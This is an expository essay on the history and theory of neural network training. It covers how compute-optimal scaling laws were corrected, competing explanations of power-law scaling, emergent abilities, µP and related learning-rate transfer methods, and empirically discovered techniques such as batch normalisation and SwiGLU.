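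This history shows a weakness in relying on a law without knowing its mechanism. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and experimental errors that shrink steadily as models grow can change the line's slope while leaving it straight. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the faulty result, it fitted the data with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.997 for the corrected result. The quality of the fit therefore didn't reveal the error, and there was no theory that predicted the exponent. Theorists have since derived an exponent of one half for some simplified networks, but only after experiments had suggested it.

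Kaplan and colleagues noticed in the original paper that their formulas would eventually contradict each other. If data grew as slowly with compute as they advised, the loss they predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss that so little data could support. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and guessed that language models might reach their best possible performance there. Olmo 3 was trained with slightly more compute than that, and models have kept improving. The contradiction nearly disappears if data grows as the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised. It was a clue that the original advice was wrong, and a theory might have helped someone recognize it.

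The lack of an explanation for scaling laws probably led developers to train oversized models for about two years. They still found the mistake by running more and better experiments.

Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in the corrected law too. The program Hoffmann's team used to fit the formula had stopped too early, and the resulting constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla with 20. The published margin of error was also far too narrow. Such a narrow margin would have required roughly 600,000 training runs. The refitted constants agree with the figure of 20, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the original advice. But the predictions become less certain for budgets further from those tested. For a budget of 10²⁶ operations, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40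 tokens per parameter was consistent with the data.

Fitting scaling laws to small models saves compute, but small models also cause much of the difficulty in finding an accurate law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they saw no law. With 64 they saw a law, but it extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters. About 8 per cent of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million. A scaling law therefore describes well-tuned models, and a team that tunes too little may wrongly conclude that no law exists.

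### Candidate explanations of the power law

Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which physicists first found by measurement and later derived from the motion of molecules. They hoped that scaling laws could likewise be derived from an underlying theory, as thermodynamics can be from statistical mechanics.

One proposal explains scaling laws by the dimension of the data, which is the number of independent ways the data can vary. An image has millions of pixel values, but realistic images vary in far fewer independent ways, such as the lighting or the angle of a face. Suppose a network learns by covering the space of possibilities with small patches, and a larger network can use more of them. Making the patches half as wide takes twice as many along a line, four times as many on a flat surface and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. The error then falls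 as a power of the number of patches, and the higher the dimension, the smaller the exponent. This would explain why progress requires such large increases in scale. But to make a prediction for language, researchers need a reliable measure of its dimension, and it isn't obvious which of a network's many internal spaces they should measure.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful skills first. For example, a network often needs to close a bracket but only occasionally needs to know the capital of Burkina Faso. If the frequencies follow a power law, so does the remaining loss. Suppose a skill's usefulness is proportional to its rank to the power −1.5. Then the total usefulness of the unlearned skills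 is inversely proportional to the square root of the number learned, so going from 100 skills to 10,000 removes nine tenths of the remaining loss.

Michaud and colleagues used the gradients of a language model to sort its behaviour into skills automatically. They tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed a power law of the kind needed to match the measured exponent. Even if they are right about the skills, the exponent also depends on how the network learns them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares two cases. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss in the example above falls as a power law in training time with exponent 0.33. If the network learns the skills one after another, the exponent is 0.5.

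A third explanation comes from the geometry of the network's internal signals. A language model must represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many other concepts, in a space with at most a few thousand dimensions. A space cannot have more mutually perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so the model uses directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. Each overlap causes a little interference between unrelated concepts. In a space with m dimensions, the square of the overlap between two random directions averages 1/m, so doubling the width of the network halves this interference.

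In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested the idea in a very simple network with adjustable superposition. With little superposition, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, much as Michaud and colleagues would expect. With strong superposition, the loss fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the network's width, for a wide range of frequencies. They then found strong superposition in four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The loss of these models fell in proportion to 1/m^0.91, with an error of 0.04 in the exponent. This exponent is close to the predicted 1, though the simple network leaves out the transformer's layers.

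Liu and Gore (2026) go further in *Neural Scaling Universality*, claiming that the exponents are the same for nearly all current language models, whatever text they learn from. In their account, one part of the loss falls as 1/width, another as 1/depth because layers average out one another's errors, and a third as 1/(training time)^(1/3). The number of parameters, N, grows as width squared times depth, so if width and depth grow together, the first two parts both fall as 1/N^(1/3). Different data would change the constants A and B but not the exponents.

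The exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, are both close to one third. Equal exponents also imply that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues would have had a reason to recheck their experiments if this theory had existed in 2020. Liu and Gore call their claim a hypothesis that needs more testing. They mostly assumed the exponents when fitting the data, and one of their model families covers too narrow a range of sizes to settle the question of width and depth.

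In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) come closest to predicting an exponent in advance, by deriving it from the statistics of the text. Earlier words help to predict later ones, but less so as the distance between them grows. They argue that in a small dataset, coincidences hide the weak long-distance connections. More data makes these connections detectable, so the model can use words further back.

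Two measured numbers turn this into a prediction. The first, β, measures how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, as n^−β. Chance fluctuations in a dataset of P tokens shrink as P^−½. The greatest usable distance is the one at which the connection and the fluctuations are equal, so it grows as P^(1/2β). The second number, γ, measures how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the reader sees more of the preceding text. The avoidable part of the loss then falls as P^(−γ/2β).

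Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories, which gives an exponent of 0.185. The exponent for a collection of Wikipedia articles was 0.141. Ten times as much data should therefore remove about 35 per cent of the avoidable loss on the stories and 28 per cent on the articles. When they trained transformers from scratch on both collections, the losses fell at about the predicted rates, even though they had not adjusted any constant to fit the predictions to the results.

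This is an advance over fitting a curve and reading off its slope, but it has two limitations. First, there are too many possible passages of text to measure γ by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained models. Different architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text, but the prediction still requires training some models. Second, the experiments were small. The models made effective use of at most a few tens of tokens of context, while current models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once.

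Cagnetta and colleagues say that the exponent depends on the text, but Liu and Gore disagree. Both could be right within limits, since the first theory covers models held back only by the amount of data, and the second covers large training runs that see each token about once. To test the theories against each other, researchers could train models in a single pass over two collections with very different values of γ and β and compare the exponents.

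Such tests need care, because a measured exponent depends partly on the formula used to fit it. Kaplan and colleagues reported a data exponent of 0.095, about a quarter of the refitted Chinchilla value. Their formula had no constant term E, so its predicted loss approaches zero as data increases. To pass through the same points, a curve that approaches zero has to be flatter than one that approaches 1.8.

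### From loss to abilities

The formula puts Chinchilla's loss 0.026 below Gopher's, but it has no term for exam scores, either overall or by subject. Hoffmann and colleagues also tested both models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Gopher answered 60.0 per cent correctly and Chinchilla 67.6 per cent. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4 per cent in June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. But it did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

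Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in the loss might hide what look like sudden changes in ability. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues gave examples. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On some tasks, such as multi-step arithmetic, scores stayed near zero or near chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

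Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps often came from the scoring method. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model's accuracy on each token rises steadily from 60 to 80 to 95 per cent, its score jumps from 0.6 to 11 to 60 per cent. Many of the jumps disappeared with a measure that gives partial credit.

Later work supports a position between the two. Lourie and colleagues, reviewing the research in 2026, report that choosing the measure carefully removes only some of the irregularity. The strict measure is often the one that matters, since a bank transfer goes to the wrong account even if nine of the ten digits in the account number are correct. If the jump comes only from scoring, a forecaster may be able to predict the accuracy on each token and calculate the strict score from it. This works less well when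 errors on different tokens are related, or when the ability depends on several other abilities that appear at different times.

The theory of separate skills could explain how a model's loss falls smoothly while its abilities appear suddenly. If a model learns thousands of skills, each one abruptly, then learning any single skill barely changes the average loss. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence for something like this. When researchers split a language model's loss by groups of examples, they found sudden improvements that were not visible in the average. Other researchers found that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. This helps explain jumps after they happen, but forecasting one would require knowing which skills a task needs and how close the model is to learning each.

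Researchers have also tried to predict task scores directly from the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) collected existing results and found that the scores followed a straight line, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely.

Average loss is an imperfect guide to a model's abilities partly because it gives every token equal weight. In the sentence "The total is 4,817", for example, only the digits show whether the model can add. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) also reports that models trained with the same compute on different data got different scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and on a set of hard reasoning tasks. A developer who changes the mixture of training data therefore can't assume that the old relation between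 compute and ability still holds.

The relationship between loss and ability is much more regular when the training data is held fixed. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on a finding by other researchers that models trained on the same data have the same abilities once they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size, hyperparameters or architecture. This helps developers compare two designs, because the one with the lower loss should also be more capable. It helps less in predicting what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has yet reached, because the scaling law predicts only the loss, and nobody has measured the abilities that go with it.

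*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a trained neural network, rather than a simple formula, to predict a model's future scores from its losses on individual tokens. As models grow, their performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few, and no one family of curves fits all these patterns. Across 66 tasks, the network predicted accuracy 44 per cent better on average than the usual S-shaped curves did. However, someone would have to study the network itself to learn why performance on a particular task improves or gets worse.

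## How theory of training sets the learning rate of large models

Theory has probably helped developers more with setting the learning rate than with anything else. They find the best rate for a small model by trial and error, then use a formula to convert it into a rate for a model hundreds of times bigger.

Without the formula, a rate that suits a small model can keep a large one from training well. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers of different widths (the number of neurons in a layer). The best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold between width 256 and width 8,192. At the rate that suited the narrowest network, the widest one did very badly or failed to train. Few developers can afford to try dozens of rates on a model that costs millions of dollars to train once.

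### Lazy and rich networks

The formula came from studying networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer. Nobody can build such a network, but physicists also derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles, and it works well for a real container of gas. In a very wide layer, no single neuron matters much, and averages over the neurons follow fairly simple equations.

In 2018 theorists worked out how one kind of infinitely wide network trains, and found that it could fit its data while its internal signals hardly changed. Such networks are now called "lazy". For example, suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, each with a signal of about 1, and the output is a weighted sum of these signals. With the usual random starting weights of about 0.01, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the output is also about 1. Training can raise the output by 1 by changing each signal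 by only 0.01, up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative, because 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. In a wider layer, each signal has to change even less.

Theorists can solve the training equations of lazy networks and accurately predict the networks' error on new data. But a lazy network keeps the random features it started with and only learns how to combine them. Simon and colleagues say that theories based on lazy networks often overestimate how much data a real network needs.

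Several groups found another way to take the limit, at about the same time. If the output weights start at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, each signal has to change by about 1, as much as its original size, to move the output by 1. The network then has to learn new features, and theorists call it "rich". Real networks can also train with or without learning new features. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three neurons. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights barely changed.

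### Why the learning rate should fall as width grows

The early theory of rich networks covered only those with one hidden layer. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended it to deep networks. They worked out how each layer's starting weights and learning rate should change with width so that every layer learns as fast as it can while its signals stay bounded. They called the result the maximal update parameterisation, or µP.

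Most language model developers use the Adam optimizer or a variant of it. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step, regardless of the gradient's size.

A neuron in a hidden layer of width n receives n signals, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Before training, the weights are random, so the n products mostly cancel, and their sum grows only as √n. Training changes the weights in a more coordinated way. The gradient for each weight is the incoming signal multiplied by an error signal that belongs to the receiving neuron. A weight on a positive signal and a weight on a negative one therefore move in opposite directions, and both changes push the neuron the same way. The n changes add up:

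change in the neuron's signal ≈ c × n × η

The number c depends on how large the incoming signals are and how much they resemble those of earlier examples, but not on the width n. To keep the change the same at every width, n × η has to stay constant, so the learning rate η has to be proportional to 1/n.

Suppose a developer finds that the best learning rate (η) for a network of width (n) 256 is 0.01, so n × η is 2.56. At width 8,192, the same rate would raise n × η to 81.92, and each step would change a neuron's signal 32 times as much. Dividing the rate by 32 gives 0.0003125 and brings n × η back to 2.56.

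This answer assumes that the changes line up. If they cancelled as random numbers do, their sum would grow as √n, and the developer should divide the rate by only √32, which gives about 0.0018.

The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of n numbers, is an exception. It looks up one row of a table and does not sum across the width, so its learning rate should stay at 0.01. A single rate for the whole network either makes the hidden layers unstable or leaves the embedding layer nearly untrained. Yang and colleagues say this is why very wide transformers did worse under the conventional method than under µP, even at their best single rate.

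### Tuning a small model to train a large one

With µP, developers can tune hyperparameters on a small proxy model and copy them to the large target model, where the formula adjusts them for each layer. Yang and colleagues tried this on two language models that were large for academic research at the time.

| | BERT-large | GPT-3, 6.7-billion version |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the target | 350 million | 6.7 billion |
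| Parameters in the proxy | 13 million | 40 million |
| Cost of tuning | About one full training run of the target | 7 per cent of a full training run |
| Loss with earlier settings | 1.731 | 2.03 |
| Loss with transferred settings | 1.683 | 1.98 |

For BERT-large, the search covered 256 combinations of settings. Copying the best settings to the large model without µP made its training diverge. The GPT-3 proxy had a width of 256 and the target model a width of 4,096, so under µP the target's hidden layers used a learning rate 16 times smaller than the proxy's. The resulting model did about as well overall as a published GPT-3 model with twice as many parameters.

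Yang and colleagues reported two flaws in their GPT-3 comparison. Their rerun of the original model mistakenly used a different method of tracking word positions, and they had to train the new model with more precise arithmetic after numerical errors repeatedly disrupted training. These differences may explain some of the improvement. The test on a small translation model was cleaner. With the same compute, the team could try 5 settings on the full-size model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. Searching on the smaller model gave better and more consistent translations.

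They also used the method in reverse, on a language model with 6 billion parameters that kept diverging partway through training. They converted its settings for a model with 100 million parameters, reproduced the failure there, and fixed it by searching for better settings at the smaller size.

Developers soon adopted the idea. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several open models that use versions of µP, including ones from Cohere and the Falcon team. Configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that it also used µP. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the work on µP, though this is only weak evidence that OpenAI used it.

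A model with 40 million parameters performs much worse than one with 6.7 billion, so the two have not converged on the same behaviour. Yang and colleagues left unexplained why their best hyperparameters nearly agree anyway. The method would be useless if the hyperparameters settled only at widths where the model had stopped improving, because nobody would need the larger model. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that the best hyperparameters depend on a few summary statistics that settle quickly as width grows, but they say that theory still does not fully account for the method's success.

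### Making networks deeper

Large models also have more layers than small ones, and µP in its original form doesn't correct for that. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, which is the input to the next layer. If the additions from L layers point in the same direction, the total grows as L, and if they point in random directions, it grows as √L. Designers can keep the total from growing with depth by multiplying each addition by 1/L in the first case or 1/√L in the second.

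Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared the factors 1/√L and 1/L in networks with 2 to 128 layers. Only with 1/L did the best learning rate stay the same as depth increased, although Greg Yang and others had argued that no such factor could achieve this. They explain the difference with the theory of lazy and rich networks. With 1/√L, individual layers become lazy as the network gets deeper, whereas with 1/L every layer keeps learning features. They call the 1/L version CompleteP. In models with 1.9 billion parameters, it reached the same loss as µP with 12 per cent less compute at the best ratio of width to depth, and 34 per cent less with 179 layers.

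The result also changes older advice about the ratio of a network's width to its number of layers. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that this ratio should be about 100, and many developers followed this advice. With CompleteP, networks with a ratio of about 10 were still close to the best. The deep networks in the earlier experiments were at a disadvantage because their hyperparameters didn't suit them.

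According to theory that Simon and colleagues review, the learning rate for optimizers like Adam should grow as the square root of the batch size. This may partly explain the surprisingly high learning rate of the larger Olmo 3 model.

### Whether weight decay does most of the work

Several teams found by experiment that µP worked well in long training runs only if they also changed the weight decay. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, usually by multiplying them by 1 − ηλ, where the hyperparameter λ sets its strength. Kosson and colleagues investigated why the change helps and concluded that µP's scaling is wrong for most of training.

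They looked at the size of each update relative to the size of the weights, since the same step changes small weights proportionally more than large ones. After enough training, weight decay shrinks the weights as fast as the updates grow them. The relative size of the updates then settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ), so it depends only on the product of the learning rate η and the weight decay λ.

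In the example above, µP divides the learning rate by 32. If λ stays at 0.1, ηλ also falls by a factor of 32, and the relative updates end up about 5.7 times smaller in the wide network than in the narrow one, as µP prescribes. If the developer instead raises λ to 3.2, ηλ stays at 0.001 and the relative updates end up equal at both widths, which cancels µP's scaling. Yet when Kosson and colleagues trained language models with up to a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, the best learning rate carried over well between widths only when they raised λ to keep ηλ constant.

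Their measurements show why. µP assumes that updates line up with a layer's incoming signals much better than the existing weights do, and that this advantage grows with width. That was true at the start of training, but the advantage soon disappeared at every width. One cause is the batch size. An update combines contributions from all the tokens in a batch. When the layer processes one of those tokens, that token's own contribution adds up coherently, while those of unrelated tokens act as interference. Each unrelated contribution is weaker than the token's own by a factor of about √n, where n is the width, but there are many of them. With a million tokens in a batch and a width of 2,048, a simplified calculation puts the combined interference at about 23 times the token's own contribution. The original theory assumed that width was much larger than every other quantity, including batch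 size.

On this account, µP mostly acts as an extra warm-up. It keeps the wide network's relative updates small early in training, when the theory is right and large steps are dangerous, and weight decay then gradually raises them to the narrow network's level. Kosson and colleagues tested this by replacing µP's scaling with an added warm-up of similar shape. The best learning rate again carried over well from narrow to wide networks, though training was somewhat less stable at high rates. Lengthening the ordinary warm-up did not work.

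Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, traced µP's advantage to the learning rate of the embedding layer. They compared µP with a conventional network in which every layer's learning rate, including the embedding layer's, fell as 1/n. The two networks differed in four ways, and Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of these differences. Raising the embedding layer's rate was enough to make the conventional network nearly match µP, and lowering it in a µP network made training unstable again. They also found that weight decay made the loss follow a more predictable curve, but when the data grew along with the model, it made the loss more sensitive to errors in the transferred learning rate.

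These two results are compatible because Kosson and colleagues didn't lower the embedding layer's rate in either method they compared. The evidence on weight decay is less settled for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) treats weight decay as critical to carrying over a learning rate in such models. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) reports no significant benefit from it, but its runs lasted only 2,000 steps. Kosson and colleagues would expect some transfer even without weight decay, because the weights then grow until their relative updates are similar at every width.

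The theory also sometimes rules out learning rates that work. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) found that with the loss used for language models, a conventional network's raw outputs can grow without limit while its loss, gradients and internal signals stay stable. They still found reasoning about width surprisingly useful for predicting how the best learning rate changes.

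So µP's advice to developers was good, but partly for the wrong reasons, like the Chinchilla team's advice about model size. Its 1/n rule still has a sound derivation for the start of training, and its exception for the embedding layer has held up well. *Extending μP* (2026) derives the rule by a simpler method that also covers newer optimizers such as Muon.

### Learning mechanics and its critics

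Simon and colleagues see µP as an early success for learning mechanics. They want this theory to predict averages, such as the loss, from the basic equations of training, and to greatly reduce the need to tune hyperparameters. They offer five lines of evidence that this is possible. Theorists can solve the equations exactly for some simplified networks, and limits such as infinite width make others manageable. Some measured quantities follow simple laws, of which scaling laws are the best known. Theorists can also separate hyperparameters from one another and understand them. Networks with different designs often end up alike.

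Apart from µP, one of the theorists' best examples concerns the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent is stable only if the curvature is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The loss (θ − 3)² has a curvature of 2, so the learning rate has to be below 1, which is why a rate of 1.1 overshot further with every step. When researchers train real networks by gradient descent on the whole dataset at once, the steepest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there while the loss keeps falling. Theorists can now explain why it stops rising. The parameters begin to swing from side to side, which pushes the network towards flatter regions. Theorists cannot yet explain quantitatively why the curvature rises at all in realistic networks.

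Much of this work assumes that a finite network is a rough approximation of an infinite one, and that being finite saves compute but otherwise only makes the network worse. Simon and colleagues say this hypothesis is still unproven. It would be false if finite size had some general benefit that developers could not get another way.

Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. To those who doubt that a theory will arrive, because decades of work have not produced one, they reply that large networks are recent and easy to experiment on, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. To those who point out that theorists understand only very primitive networks, they reply that theories of small parts can be useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model, as µP shows. To those who think the explanation lies in the data, they reply that theories of learning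 and data are both necessary. They also doubt that AI working alone will suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and argue that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand.

Lawrence Chan (2026), in *Quick Paper Review*, found the last reply the weakest and was unconvinced by the paper's main claim. He thought the case that there would be some theory was stronger than the case that it would be broad or useful. He wrote that most of the research had explained facts people already knew. He accepted µP as the notable exception, but said that developers could have found such rules by experiment or with a toy model. Engineers had told him that academic theories of this kind were not useful for large language models.

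Practitioners spent years guessing the hyperparameters of large models from those of small ones, with mixed results, before theorists worked out how each layer's hyperparameters should change, even though µP's main rule takes only a few lines to derive. The list of models that use µP suggests that it has been useful in practice, though it is only one success in a large field.

A commenter on the review suggested that if sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about the best language models, the important complexity may be in the data. Chan replied that theory in 2016 had also been sophisticated and had turned out to be even less relevant, and he saw no reason to assume that a theory of data would do better. He thought simple models of superposition had been more productive than all of deep learning theory.

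Three days later, Chan partly changed his mind in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had associated infinite-width theory mainly with lazy networks and had credited µP to Greg Yang's genius. After more reading, he learned that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain about how signals travel through random networks. He now saw a research tradition that had made cumulative progress and had predictions confirmed, and said he would recommend it to young people who like mathematics more than engineering. He still thought theorists were far from explaining why large networks generalise, why particular architectures work or which features a network will learn.

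Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will eventually help with safety by identifying the quantities that regulators should care about and putting mechanistic interpretability on firmer foundations. A commenter on Chan's second post doubted that µP could lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, since it only keeps the size of a network's signals stable. Chan agreed that µP by itself has almost no bearing on safety. A good learning rate makes training cheaper, whatever goals the model ends up with. He had mentioned µP because people often dismiss deep learning theory for having no practical successes, and µP is a practical success. He added that the lack of others still counts against the field.

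## Methods found by trial before they are explained

Theorists worked out the rule for setting learning rates by network width before most developers used it, which is unusual. Most other parts of a large model came from the cycle of building and scoring that *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* describes. Someone tests a change on a small network, other developers copy it if it scores better, and any explanation comes afterward, sometimes years later.

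### Batch normalisation and its changing explanation

Deep image classifiers used to train slowly, and developers had to keep the learning rate low and choose the starting weights carefully. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced an extra layer that largely removed these difficulties. Each neuron produces one signal for every example in a batch, and the new layer rescales those signals:

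x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

Here μ is the mean of the neuron's signals over the batch and σ² is their variance. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its weights.

Suppose four images give a neuron signals of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean and variance are both 5, so the rescaled signals are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The layer then multiplies each signal by a learned number γ and adds another, β. If γ is 2 and β is 1, it passes on −1.68, 0.11, 1.89 and 3.68. Ioffe and Szegedy added γ and β so that the layer would not limit what the network could compute. If the original signals were best, the network could recover them by learning a γ of √5 and a β of 5. After training, the layer uses fixed averages from the training data, so the answer for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

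With batch normalisation, a leading image classifier reached its previous accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation was that each layer normally has to keep adjusting to new inputs during training, because the earlier layers that produce those inputs are changing too. They called this internal covariate shift and argued that holding the inputs' mean and variance steady would reduce it.

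Three years later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by putting the shift back. After each batch normalisation layer, they added random noise whose mean and spread changed at every training step. This made the signals less stable than in a plain network without batch normalisation. Yet the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the plain network. When they added the same noise to the plain network, it did not train at all.

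Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much a layer's task changes when earlier layers move, which a defender of the original explanation could say matters more than means and variances. They compared each layer's gradient before and after the earlier layers had taken their step. Batch normalisation often made the change larger. In a 25-layer network with no nonlinear steps, the plain version had almost no shift throughout training. With batch normalisation, the two gradients were almost unrelated, yet the network still did far better.

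"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so the gradient remains a good guide over a longer step and developers can use a higher learning rate. Early in training, networks with and without batch normalisation differed nearly a hundredfold in how well the gradient at one point predicted the gradient a little further on. Three other ways of rescaling the signals worked about as well, even though they made the signals' distribution shift more than in a plain network.

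This explanation is also disputed. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found no evidence that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother along the training path, at least when each step uses the whole dataset. In that setting, the maximum curvature usually settles near 2 divided by the learning rate, so two networks trained at the same learning rate should end up with similar curvature with or without batch normalisation.

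Other researchers have proposed different mechanisms. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the faster training to separating the length of the weights from their direction. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) finds that stacking many batch normalisation layers makes gradients explode, a problem that people often credit the method with preventing. In *Batch Normalization Explained* (2022), Balestriero and Baraniuk still called the method poorly understood. Most image networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and apply a linear formula in each one. They showed that batch normalisation moves the regions' boundaries to fit the data, even while the weights are still random. Several of these accounts could be true at once, and it is unclear how much of the benefit each one explains.

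The wrong explanation probably did little harm to developers using batch normalisation, because the method worked just as well whether or not they believed it. It mattered more to researchers looking for an alternative, because anyone who thought batch normalisation worked by reducing covariate shift would have had little reason to try the three other rescalings, which increase it.

### Activation functions with no explanation

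Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher, didn't give a reason at all for his best-known change to the transformer. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, which processes the signals for one token at a time. In the original design, the block computes many weighted sums of these signals, replaces the negative ones with zero and combines the results using a second set of weights. In the notation of Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*:

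original block: max(xW₁, 0) W₂

SwiGLU block: (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

The SwiGLU block computes two weighted sums where the original computes one. It applies the Swish function to the first sum and multiplies the result by the second, so the first sum acts as a gate on the second. Swish(z) is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z. If the first sum is 2 and the second is 3, Swish gives 1.76 and the product is 5.28. If the first sum is −4 instead, Swish gives about −0.07 and the product is about −0.22.

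The gated block has three sets of weights where the original has two, so Shazeer cut its width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters equal. He then trained eight versions of the same model. After a full training run, the loss was 1.677 for the original, 1.636 for SwiGLU, and 1.633 for GEGLU, which uses a slightly different gate. These improvements were much larger than the variation between repeated shorter runs of the same design, which was typically 0.01 or less. SwiGLU also raised the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, from 72.8 to 74.6, although he ran that part of the experiment only once per design. He offered no explanation in his conclusion, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

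SwiGLU was introduced in 2020, and Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen all adopted it. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons for SwiGLU's success as poorly understood. The paper tries to explain that success using condition numbers, which measure how unevenly training proceeds in different directions.

SwiGLU's gate keeps growing without limit when the first sum is large and positive. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) tests a replacement that rises to a peak and then falls back towards zero. Models with 9 million parameters performed 0.11 per cent better with the new gate, and models with 30 million performed 0.12 per cent worse, so the unlimited growth seems to make almost no difference at that scale. But suppressing it in networks already trained with SwiGLU made them perform worse. This means a trained network can rely on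 a feature that it could have done without if trained differently. Damaging a finished network therefore can't show which parts of its design are necessary.

### Gains that disappear

SwiGLU is one of the changes to the transformer that lasted, but far more have been proposed. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of them in a single codebase to check how many worked outside the papers that introduced them. They trained each on the same data, at about 223 million parameters, and found that most gave no meaningful improvement.

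The changes that did help were mostly of three kinds. Some were small, such as SwiGLU or a simpler form of normalisation. Others added parameters or made the model slower. The rest had first been developed in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used, which suggests that a method's success can depend on unreported details of the code. To rule out their own mistakes, they asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the reimplementations. The six who replied all said the reimplementations were correct.

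Inventors could still object that Narang and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for everything, so some of the changes may have failed for lack of tuning. That would defend the changes, but a developer who has to search for new settings before seeing any benefit from a change has a good reason not to adopt it.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, using 19 newer changes and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They also retrained the baseline with different random numbers to measure how much its test scores varied, which few papers proposing a change do. This matters when a field tries many ideas, because even if all 19 changes were useless, testing each at the usual 5 per cent threshold would give a 62 per cent chance of finding at least one false effect.

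After correcting for this, two changes were clearly better than the baseline and five were clearly worse. One of the two better changes, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, trained at that size and improved the average test score by 0.9 percentage points. Loss alone would have been a poor guide to some of the failures. For example, one change to attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens, raised the loss by only 2.4 per cent but cut the average test score by 16 points.

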